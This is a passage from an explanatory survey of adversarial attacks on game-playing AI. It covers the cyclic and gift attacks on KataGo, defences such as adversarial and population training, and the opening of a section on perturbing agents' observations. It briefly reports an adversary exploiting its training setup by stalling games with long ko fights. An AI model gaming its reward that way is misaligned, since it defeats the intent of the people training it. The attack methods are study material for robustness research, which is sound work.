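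The narrowing at the top is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues support with experiments on nine games. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that some of the games Czarnecki's team had classed as spinning tops, including a league of StarCraft II agents, behaved differently from others such as Hex. Such experiments can also detect cycles only among the players they include.

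The Go results are a strong reason not to take the claim as reassurance about superhuman programs. In a simplified version of the theory, every strategy belongs to a layer and beats every strategy in the layers below, so any cycle must lie within a single layer. KataGo beats novices, a novice beat the cyclic adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so all three must belong to the same layer. The theory allows this, but its layers then have little to do with what Go players mean by skill.

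A defender of the claim could reply that it concerns nearly perfect play, and that KataGo is still far from that. The reply is fair, since nobody knows how a nearly perfect player would do, but it implies that a program can be far better than any human without being near the narrow top. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warned that training can produce highly exploitable agents, and cited the exploits people had found in OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2.

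### Telling the explanations apart

Training on more rings tests whether their rarity caused the blind spot. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of self-play games, or one in 1,250, from positions with rings. Two months later, Wu reported that the network's evaluations had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving, although some kinds of position were harder to learn. This is strong evidence that rarity mattered. Researchers could check whether the network had learned a general rule by training it on rings of some sizes and testing it on others.

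If the counting hypothesis is right and the network counts eyes twice, adding a single eye to a doomed ring should make the network rate it as safe, while adding the same eye to a broken ring should not. Researchers could also replace the values in the suspect channels with those from a broken ring and check whether the evaluation improves. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports using causal tests of this kind on Leela Zero and traces its judgement of ladders to a small set of components. Even if such tests confirmed the counting hypothesis, it would explain only one family of flaws. The gift attack, described on the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, makes KataGo give away two stones without a ring.

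To isolate the effect of self-play, researchers could train the same network to predict the moves and results of human games. If it also misjudged rings, self-play could not be the main cause. If it judged them correctly, even though they are rare in human games, self-play would be the most likely cause.

The causes may also reinforce each other. In the online discussion where Wu proposed his hypothesis, a member of Wang's team asked whether the flaw came from convolutional networks or from AlphaZero-style training. Another commenter said it could be both, and gave the hypothetical example of a network that cannot recognise rings in general but can learn to avoid them in one corner of the board. An adversary would then build rings in a different corner, and further training would only move the weakness elsewhere.

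## Attempts to make Go programs robust

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have tried to fix its weakness by adding positions with ring-shaped groups of stones to its training. Tseng and colleagues tested how well this worked, then tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. They attacked each defended program with the method Wang's team had used, and their adversaries searched with 600 visits per move.

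### Starting games from rings

KataGo's developers use positional adversarial training. They write down positions in which a cyclic attack is under way, and KataGo plays both sides from there, so the method doesn't require an adversary. The share of self-play games that start this way grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more kinds of ring that caused KataGo trouble.

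The original cyclic adversary's win rate fell sharply after several hundred million training steps and eventually reached zero. Wang's team then trained that adversary for about 1,150 more GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against a May 2023 KataGo network playing with 4,096 visits.

By December 2023, KataGo had received over three times as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues resumed training the adversary for several months, repeatedly switching its opponent to KataGo's latest network. The adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original adversary, it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that still worked.

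In February 2024, the developers added positions from this adversary's games, and its win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The researchers trained the adversary from May 2023 further, for 293 GPU-days, against a KataGo network from May 2024 that is superhuman at about 64 visits. The new version builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and was still improving when the team stopped.

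Pelrine learned to carry out both new attacks by hand. The narrower one took over 20 attempts against the December network at 512 visits. According to the project page *Positional adversarial training*, he won only after he disguised the decisive threat by threatening to cut off a valuable tail of stones, a natural move even for a player who isn't trying to capture the ring. KataGo let him take the tail, then missed its last chance to save the ring. The other attack, which uses a larger ring, worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

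### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that didn't use rings. They took an early version of Wang's adversary that had not yet learned to use rings and trained it against the December 2023 network.

The adversary first learned to exploit the training setup. Any game that reached 900 moves ended, and whoever was ahead on the board won, so the adversary prolonged games with long ko fights. The team counted such games as losses for the adversary, then as worse than any ordinary loss, and the adversary stopped stalling. It later discovered the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits.

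The attack involves an adversary group that should die and has a single KataGo stone in its eye space. KataGo adds a second stone beside the first, and the adversary captures both by playing one stone. Normally KataGo could capture that stone in return, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate the whole-board position from before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary can then use its next move to make a second eye, which saves the group. KataGo had no reason to add the second stone, since the exchange would gain it nothing even if it could recapture.

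In a game on the project page, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances reaches 98% by move 24. It first offers two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless, and keeps offering them afterwards. At move 344 the gift saves a whole group. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it makes the same mistake on the other side of the board and loses by 10.5 points.

The network's inputs include the superko rule and the moves that the rule forbids. David Wu examined the network's raw output in these positions and found that changing the type of superko rule did not change its predictions. His explanation is that the type of rule almost never matters. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves happen in a different order and the gift is harmless. The network has probably learned that the shape is safe and missed the rare exception.

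If Wu is right, the gift and cyclic attacks both work because the network relies on a pattern that holds in nearly all its training games, and the adversary steers the game to an exception. But search corrects the gift mistake much more easily than the cyclic one, because the damage follows within two or three moves. The adversary's win rate drops steeply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. After the developers added gift positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network.

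The gift attack is also hard for people to carry out. Pelrine managed it when KataGo used a single visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that part of the board enough to find what follows. The trained adversary, which can run KataGo's network during the game, is probably much better at creating such positions.

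### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that people already know about, so Tseng and colleagues tried iterated adversarial training. They began with the undefended KataGo network $v_0$ and a cyclic adversary $a_0$. In round $n$, they trained $v_{n-1}$ against $a_{n-1}$ to produce $v_n$, then trained $a_{n-1}$ against $v_n$ to produce $a_n$.

The victim played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. In trial runs, a much larger share of adversary games had often made it worse at ordinary Go, while a much smaller share had slowed its progress in learning to defend. The final victim, $v_9$, was still clearly superhuman but somewhat weaker than the network it started from, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits.

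With 256 visits, every victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained on. Victims rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were very poor Go players. Later victims kept their defences against earlier adversaries, probably because games from all previous rounds stayed in the training data. The training therefore did not cycle through the same strategies, as pure self-play can in rock-paper-scissors.

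It didn't produce a robust program either. The team trained one last adversary, $a_9$, against the final victim, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, so two quite different kinds of adversarial training had left an overlapping weakness.

All nine adversaries attacked rings. They varied the ring's size and position, and especially the group inside it. One put a very large group there, some used groups involving one or more kos, and the last settled on a small diamond. A person who knew how to deal with one of these would almost certainly know how to deal with all of them, because the inner group has few liberties and capturing it in time saves the ring. But the victims had to learn each variation more or less separately.

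An outside attacker would not normally have the intermediate victims to train against. To simulate such an attacker, the researchers trained two more adversaries directly against $v_9$, starting from older adversaries that had never played a defended program.

One adversary, called the atari adversary, leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that their chains have only one liberty left. Meanwhile, it leads the victim to build a ring containing bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. A bamboo joint is normally a very safe connection, because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play the other. In the final position, the adversary threatens to split a joint, and the victim connects it. This fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The victim could have saved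 the ring by capturing some of the stones in atari.

The atari adversary won 81% of games against $v_9$ when $v_9$ used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The other adversary passes several times at the start and then also attacks a ring. Its win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. Both adversaries searched slightly more than $v_9$ did at 512 visits, but this doesn't explain their success, since the second adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

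The steep decline is the best evidence that iterated training helped. The original adversary had quickly become effective against deep search by the undefended KataGo, while these two stopped improving. But the original had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits. With further training, the atari adversary might also have found such a strategy, and $a_9$ proves they exist.

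### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

If convolutional networks misjudge rings because their layers process the board locally, a vision transformer might not have this flaw. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch using only self-play. They began with a 4-layer network, which could generate games quickly. When its progress slowed, they trained an 8-layer network on its games and continued self-play with that, then did the same with 16 layers. Training took 563 GPU-days in total, a small fraction of what KataGo had used.

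The resulting program is estimated to play just below the level of the best human in history at 32,768 visits per move, and above it at 65,536. A version running on many parallel threads reached ninth place on the KGS server. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the third after misplaying Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. It had not been trained on the variations that fixed the same weakness in KataGo.

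The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, without any training against it. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand and found this the easiest of his new attacks to carry out. The retrained adversary was also highly effective against a small convolutional network trained in a similar way, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness peculiar to transformers.

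The transformer has only 16 layers, but that alone is a poor explanation for its errors about rings, because it also makes them on small boards. The researchers point out that a smaller board should make rings easier to analyse with so few layers, yet the adversary still beat the transformer on a 13-by-13 board. They also built an 11-by-11 position that Black is winning, in which the transformer gave White an average win probability of 79.9% at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. More search corrected the 79.9% estimate, and a much deeper transformer might do better.

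The transformer's failure is less surprising given that KataGo's convolutional network could already use information from the whole board. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that one of his first improvements was to let the network gather this information within a single layer.

Combining convolutional and transformer blocks may still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduces ResTNet, which alternates the two. The original cyclic adversary's attacks succeeded 70.44% of the time on average against the comparison network, and much less often against ResTNet. However, this was a test against a fixed attack, and KataGo passed such a test after its early adversarial training before retrained adversaries beat it.

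### Cheaper to block than to find

The table summarizes the main results. The last column gives the adversary's training compute as a share of the victim's, including the compute used to train earlier versions of the adversary. For the undefended network, the share is 10% rather than the 14% Wang and colleagues reported, because Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's training used more compute.

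| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (undefended) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
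| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training ($v_9$) | Ninth-round ($a_9$) | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Every defended program lost to an adversary that had trained against it. The defences did make KataGo harder to beat, since none of the new adversaries did nearly as well against deep search as the original had. It is less clear that they increased the compute needed for an attack. An attacker starting from scratch would have needed 2,223 GPU-days for the original adversary and 3,671 for the one with the large ring. But someone who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days, under 1% of the compute used to train the victim and about a quarter of what each of the two previous retraining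 runs took. The researchers think one of those runs was slow because of its long sequence of victims and an unlucky choice of ring, so the drop in compute doesn't mean that KataGo was getting easier to exploit.

Blocking a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the first round, the victim's results levelled off after 14 GPU-days. If researchers could generate varied attacks with little compute, they might be able to train a Go program against enough of them that an attacker could find no useful new ones.

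This seems difficult, given Wu's description of the problem. Rings differ in size, whether they contain an eye, how large the eye is, the liberties of every group involved, and whether there is a ko. The ring may also be racing to capture a group outside it. These features combine, so even six of them with three variants each would give 729 kinds of position. An adversary is not rewarded for exploring them all and can keep using the first one that works, so nine rounds of training sample only a few.

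People can use general rules instead of learning the combinations one by one. Wu's example is a rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones, which don't help a group to live. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points at its corners. The rule fails for a group that loops back on itself, where two apparently false eyes can keep the group alive. This exception confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it. The networks seem to need a great many examples, and still make mistakes in unusual cases.

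All these experiments also freeze the victim while the adversary trains. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could instead keep learning while someone tries to exploit it. Since defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, the defender might keep up, but they did not test this. Continued learning would not protect people who download a network and run it unchanged.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

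KataGo's developers continued to correct blind spots through 2025. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a network that competitive users trained separately in late 2024 may therefore lack some of these fixes, and Go networks in general are still relatively weak in capturing races and situations with very large groups.

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it once got wrong. But he calls the problem "still unsolved", because the network will still misjudge some specific combination of a large ring and other features. He gives no error rate, and even a low one would offer little protection, because an adversary needs only one such configuration that it can reach reliably.

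In October 2025, KataGo's developers released a feature for handling blind spots during analysis. If a user steps forward through a variation until the program finds a strong move it had missed, the program can retain that discovery when the user steps back. This is useful for studying a game, but someone has to lead the program to the right move first. The feature is off by default and does not change the network.

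The largest recent change is KataGo's move to transformers. Its May 2026 release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, added experimental support for training them. According to the update log on KataGo's training site, the first release that could play with them came out on 29 July, and they entered the main training run on 25 August. The strongest network in that run is now a transformer. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably still holding the new networks back.

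Neither the log nor the release notes up to May contain results on cyclic positions for any network, including the new transformers. The earlier vision transformer's vulnerability is a reason not to assume that the new ones are safe, but it is only a rough guide, because that network was far weaker and had not trained on KataGo's collection of cyclic positions.

There also appears to be no published attack on a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The newest network known to have faced an adversary trained against it dates from May 2024, when KataGo was already starting to release larger and stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack those because the adversary's search runs inside a modified copy of KataGo, which they would have had to update first. The lack of reported defeats since then may therefore mean only that nobody has repeated the work.

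## Training against populations and towards equilibrium

Tseng and colleagues attacked defended Go programs that had all learned mostly from self-play. They suggest that other training methods might automatically discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train programs not to lose to them. Some of these methods replace the single self-play opponent with a population of opponents, while others aim directly at an equilibrium.

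### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that keeps every policy it trains:

1. Start with a small set of policies for each player.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which a player's only decision is which policy to use. Its solution gives each policy $\pi_k$ a probability $\sigma_k$.
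4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture, so that it approximates a best response:

$$\pi' \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_k \sigma_k\, u(\pi, \pi_k).$$

5. Add $\pi'$ to the set and return to step 2.

Step 4 is the same problem as training an adversary against a frozen victim, except that the victim is now a mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from a set that holds only rock, the algorithm runs like this:

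| Policies in the set | Solution | Best response | Exploitability of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None does better than break even | 0 |

After learning scissors, pure self-play would return to rock, but PSRO keeps the earlier policies in its set, so it finds the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors. Until then, its solution is as exploitable as the rock it started with.

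If the best responses are exact and step 3 finds an equilibrium, PSRO becomes an older algorithm called double oracle. Double oracle provably converges in finite two-player zero-sum games, though in the worst case only after adding every strategy in the game. If step 3 instead puts all the weight on the newest policy, PSRO becomes the cycling form of self-play, and if it weights all earlier policies equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play.

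Suppose the set contains KataGo, the cyclic adversary and a novice. The adversary always beats KataGo, KataGo always beats the novice, and the novice always beats the adversary. The payoffs are then those of rock-paper-scissors, and the solution uses each policy a third of the time. A new policy that played like KataGo but defended its rings would be a good response to this mixture, because it would beat the adversary and the novice and break even with KataGo. Using it all the time would solve the enlarged game. But its defense might work only against this adversary's form of the attack, and PSRO would then need to find another adversary.

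Lanctot and colleagues tested how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners in laser tag, where players on a grid tag each other with light beams. They trained pairs of agents in separate runs, then matched agents from different runs. On one map, agents trained by ordinary independent learning earned 72% less combined reward with a partner from another run than with their own. The drop was 15% for agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO. This shows less overfitting to one partner, but it doesn't show resistance to attack, because the unfamiliar partners weren't trained to exploit the agents they played.

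The researchers measured exploitability in Leduc poker. PSRO improved faster at first than a neural version of fictitious play, but ended up more exploitable. They think this is because PSRO picks one complete policy at the start of a game and follows it to the end, while neural fictitious play learns how to mix its actions at each decision. However, PSRO won more than neural fictitious play against weak fixed opponents.

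Every round of PSRO requires a full reinforcement learning run, and with $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, the payoff table has $K^n$ entries. Researchers are still trying to make PSRO more efficient. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove game simulation from the algorithm, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to learn from fewer games.

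### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used a related method for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of 12 learning agents that regularly add frozen copies of themselves as opponents. All 12 start from networks trained to imitate human games. The league has three kinds of agent:

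- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games by self-play and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% are against past exploiters and old main agents that they can no longer beat, if there are any.
- Three main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once one beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league stores a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting network.
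- Six league exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. They sometimes reset too, so that they don't keep refining the same idea.

Uniform sampling would waste many games on opponents that an agent already beats. AlphaStar instead picks opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p .$$

Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against each of nine old opponents, but only 10% against a new exploiter. It would meet the exploiter in one game out of ten with uniform sampling, and in nine out of ten with $p = 2$. An agent trained against a uniform mixture could ignore a rare exploit and still have a high average win rate.

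Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in shorter runs with one race and one map. Relative population performance measures how well the best mixture of agents from one league does against agents from another.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

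Both kinds of exploiter helped, and they improved the population score much more than one might expect from the Elo ratings. Elo can also miss weaknesses against particular opponents. Without exploiters, pure self-play reached 1519, almost as high as the 1540 for an equal mix of self-play and prioritised past opponents, but its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mix.

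Among agents of one race, the final league also contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, counting only win rates of at least 70%. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. So the main agents mostly improved in a consistent order, and the exploiters supplied the non-transitive strategies that self-play would rarely have produced.

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but it played under anonymous accounts against opponents who couldn't study it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games don't directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. The population score doesn't measure this either, because it covers only opponents already in the league. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained towards specified goals are much better at finding weaknesses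 than AlphaStar's were, so the original league probably missed some weaknesses.

The league also takes a lot of computing power. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's specialised AI processors for 44 days, which adds up to almost 17,000 processor-days. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to follow the same design, generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI used a simpler population for OpenAI Five, which plays the five-a-side video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the latest policy played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), each old version had a score that set how often it appeared, so that training concentrated on useful opponents. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world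 champions in two straight games.

A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, partly to see whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them, or 99.0% without the 3,140 games that counted as wins because the humans abandoned them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team won 10 of them.

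Those 10 wins suggest that the team had found a repeatable way to win, but they don't show whether it was an exploit or just very good play. People had found exploits in OpenAI's earlier one-on-one Dota program. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes one in which a player got dozens of the program's computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map until the program lost its tower.

The public trial was also a small search for weaknesses. GamesBeat reports that all the human games contained about as much play as OpenAI Five generated in 12 minutes of training. The cyclic adversary played about a million games against KataGo during training, and no one had found the exploit by hand beforehand. OpenAI Five's record is good evidence that casual opponents seldom find a weakness, but weaker evidence about what a trained adversary would find.

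### Fresh adversaries against a population-trained agent

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained new adversaries against agents that had been defended by training against a population of opponents. The two games, Simple Push and a zero-sum version of laser tag, were much simpler than the humanoid contests. In Simple Push, one agent knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out.

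Their method trains one agent, the protagonist, against $n$ opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between improving the opponents against a frozen protagonist and improving the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. Each opponent trains for as many timesteps as the protagonist, so the total number of timesteps is $n + 1$ times the protagonist's.

In laser tag, the self-play agents trained for 25 million timesteps, and a new adversary needed fewer than 15 million on average to outperform one. Against a protagonist trained with 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many. Training that protagonist and its opponents took about 2 billion timesteps, 81 times as many as self-play. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the agents trained with 80 opponents on average. They did worse over time against self-play agents, possibly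 because their own training was unstable.

The results were better in Simple Push. Adversaries needed to train for at least as many timesteps as the defended agent had, and training against two opponents protected the agent as well as training against 16. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the game has few broad strategies. If so, the size of the population an agent needs depends on the number of different strategies in a game, which could be very large in Go.

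Simple Push also gave some evidence about why agents are vulnerable. The attack failed in the original game but worked after the researchers added a channel that let each agent send one of 50 meaningless symbols to the other. The channel did not affect rewards or movement, and a perfect player would ignore it, so the adversary must have been using it to confuse the victim.

### Minimising regret in poker

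Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) approaches equilibrium without training best responses. A player's regret $R_t(a)$ for action $a$ is how much more it would have earned so far by always taking that action. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their regrets, ignoring negative ones:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_t(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R_t(b), 0)} .$$

Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have earned 1 more and scissors 2 more, so the player's next policy is to play paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. These policies can keep swinging between moves, but if both players learn this way, their regret per game shrinks towards zero and their average policies converge to an equilibrium.

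In poker, CFR keeps separate regrets for each situation a player can distinguish, such as holding a certain hand after a certain sequence of bets. It weights each situation by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead there if the player tried to reach it. Making the regrets small in every situation also makes the average policy's exploitability small.

CFR has produced the strongest results of any method in this section, measured by exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues note that researchers used a version of it to solve two-player limit hold'em in 2015. A few years earlier, the best program that Johanson and colleagues had measured in that game lost 135 thousandths of a big blind per game to the opponent best able to exploit it. CFR was also a major component of Libratus, which beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, though those wins don't establish an upper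 limit on its exploitability.

The guarantee applies only to the game that CFR solves, which for no-limit hold'em was usually a simplified version. The original algorithm also has to go through the whole game tree on every pass, which is impossible in Go. Versions with neural networks can learn from sampled games instead, but correcting for the sampling can make their training data very noisy.

In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) instead improve a policy directly against its worst-case opponent. They prove that the policy's exploitability converges to zero, and in four benchmark games it converged about as fast as with CFR. The method needs a new best response whenever the policy changes, so it has the same difficulty with large games.

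### Regularised learning and DeepNash

DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which pieces their opponent has where. Tseng and colleagues put its game tree at $10^{175}$ times the size of Go's. DeepNash learns by self-play, without search, and uses regularisation to stop its policy from going in circles. Rudolph and colleagues describe a closely related method, magnetic mirror descent, whose update shows how this works:

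$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

The first term favours actions with a high value $q(a)$. KL measures how different two policies are, so the second term keeps the policy near a reference policy $\rho$, and the third limits how far the policy moves in one step.

In the earlier example, a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, so the best response is to always play paper. With an even mixture as the reference, $\alpha = 1$ and no limit on the step size, the regularised response is about 37% paper, 33% rock and 30% scissors. This is closer to the even mixture than the first player's policy. If each player keeps responding to the other in this way, both approach the even mixture instead of cycling.

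In most games, the penalty also shifts the equilibrium. DeepNash's learning method, R-NaD, corrects for this by repeatedly replacing the reference policy with the policy it has reached. Proofs in this area usually cover simpler settings than a large neural network. For example, *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that self-play with its method comes close to a regularised equilibrium at some point in training, though not necessarily at the end.

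DeepNash reached the top three on an online Stratego platform, playing against human experts. Stratego is much too large for anyone to calculate exploitability exactly, so it is unclear how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium.

### A comparison by exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues tested R-NaD in five games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The games were a small version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They compared R-NaD with PSRO, neural fictitious play, a neural version of CFR called ESCHER, and three policy-gradient methods, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward, and researchers had generally considered plain ones such as PPO unsuitable for games with hidden information.

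The team tried 50 settings for every method in every game, then reran the best five with new random seeds. The three policy-gradient methods were the least exploitable overall and did about equally well. R-NaD and neural fictitious play sometimes matched them but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO generally did badly too, although some runs found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex.

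Plain PPO probably has a poor reputation partly because earlier researchers used settings from single-player problems. Rudolph and colleagues gave it a stronger reward for keeping its actions random, which works much like the pull towards an even mixture in magnetic mirror descent. Their results show that simple regularisation can work as well as much more complicated algorithms, but they don't show that unregularised self-play is safe.

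The comparison is limited because four of its five games are similar and it included only the original PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. Each run also lasted only 10 million steps, which particularly disadvantages PSRO because it must train a new best response in every round. In early experiments, all the methods were still improving after that point.

### Would these methods stop the cyclic attack?

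Tseng and colleagues propose both PSRO and DeepNash's method as possible defences for Go, but no published work appears to test either against the cyclic attack. The results from poker may not carry over. A poker player has to randomise, because an opponent could otherwise work out which cards they hold. In Go, both players see the whole board, so a perfect player never needs to randomise. KataGo loses because it misjudges positions with rings, and finding better probabilities for its existing strategies wouldn't correct that. Training against a population would help only if it exposed KataGo to enough of those positions.

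Whether PSRO finds a weakness depends on how good its best responses are. If they are exact, PSRO can stop when a new response gains nothing, because the mixture is then an equilibrium. But when a trained response gains nothing, it may only mean that the training got stuck or ended too early. Wang and colleagues' first adversary learned the passing trick after 20 GPU-days and never learned to attack cyclic groups. If PSRO had stopped training each best response at that point, it could have fixed the passing trick and left the cyclic weakness in place.

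The nine rounds of adversarial training in Go are probably the closest existing experiment to training against a population. The defended program kept training on games from all the earlier rounds but still lost to a new ring attack. But each adversary started from the previous one, which may have kept the attacks too similar. AlphaStar avoids this by resetting its exploiters, and PSRO would also choose its mixture of opponents by solving the game among them.

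A full test would take a lot of compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the original cyclic adversary took 10% as much compute as training KataGo, so training ten best responses of that quality from scratch would take as much as training KataGo. Starting games from selected positions might reduce the compute needed. MAESTRO, a method in Samvelyan (2024), *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, stores a separate collection of difficult environments for each opponent in its population. In Go, these could be positions where a ring is already half built, so that an exploiter wouldn't have to learn how to reach them.

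## Attacks on what an agent observes

An attacker who can alter the victim's input needs more access than one who only plays against the victim, but has more freedom, because the attacker can make the victim observe things that aren't there. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used an existing method for fooling image classifiers to show that such attacks work on trained agents.

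### Small changes to the screen

Huang's team attacked networks that play four Atari video games. Each network receives the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, as brightness values between 0 and 1. The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, adds

$$\delta = \epsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x, a^*)\bigr)$$

to the input $x$. Here $a^*$ is the action the network prefers, and the loss $J$ rises as the probability of that action falls. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction.

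Tiny changes add up because the network has 28,224 inputs. Suppose each had a linear effect on an output, with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every input by 0.001 in the worst direction would shift the output by 0.28. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the output by about 0.002.

In many cases, a perturbation of $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the victim's score by at least half. This perturbation is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so converting the altered screen to that format would erase it. An attacker would have to change the input values inside the system, just before they reach the network.

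Large changes to a few pixels did even more damage for the same total amount of change. In Pong, one such attack drew a false ball below the real one, and the victim missed the real ball. Attackers who couldn't read the victim's weights calculated the changes using another network trained for the same game. This was less effective but still lowered scores considerably in most games, even when the two networks were trained with different learning algorithms.

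### Choosing the moment and the destination

Huang's attack alters every frame and treats each one separately. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the fact that an agent makes a sequence of decisions, only some of which matter. In Pong, it makes little difference where the paddle moves while the ball is far away. The attacker estimates how much a decision matters from the gap between the victim's most and least preferred actions,

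$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s),$$

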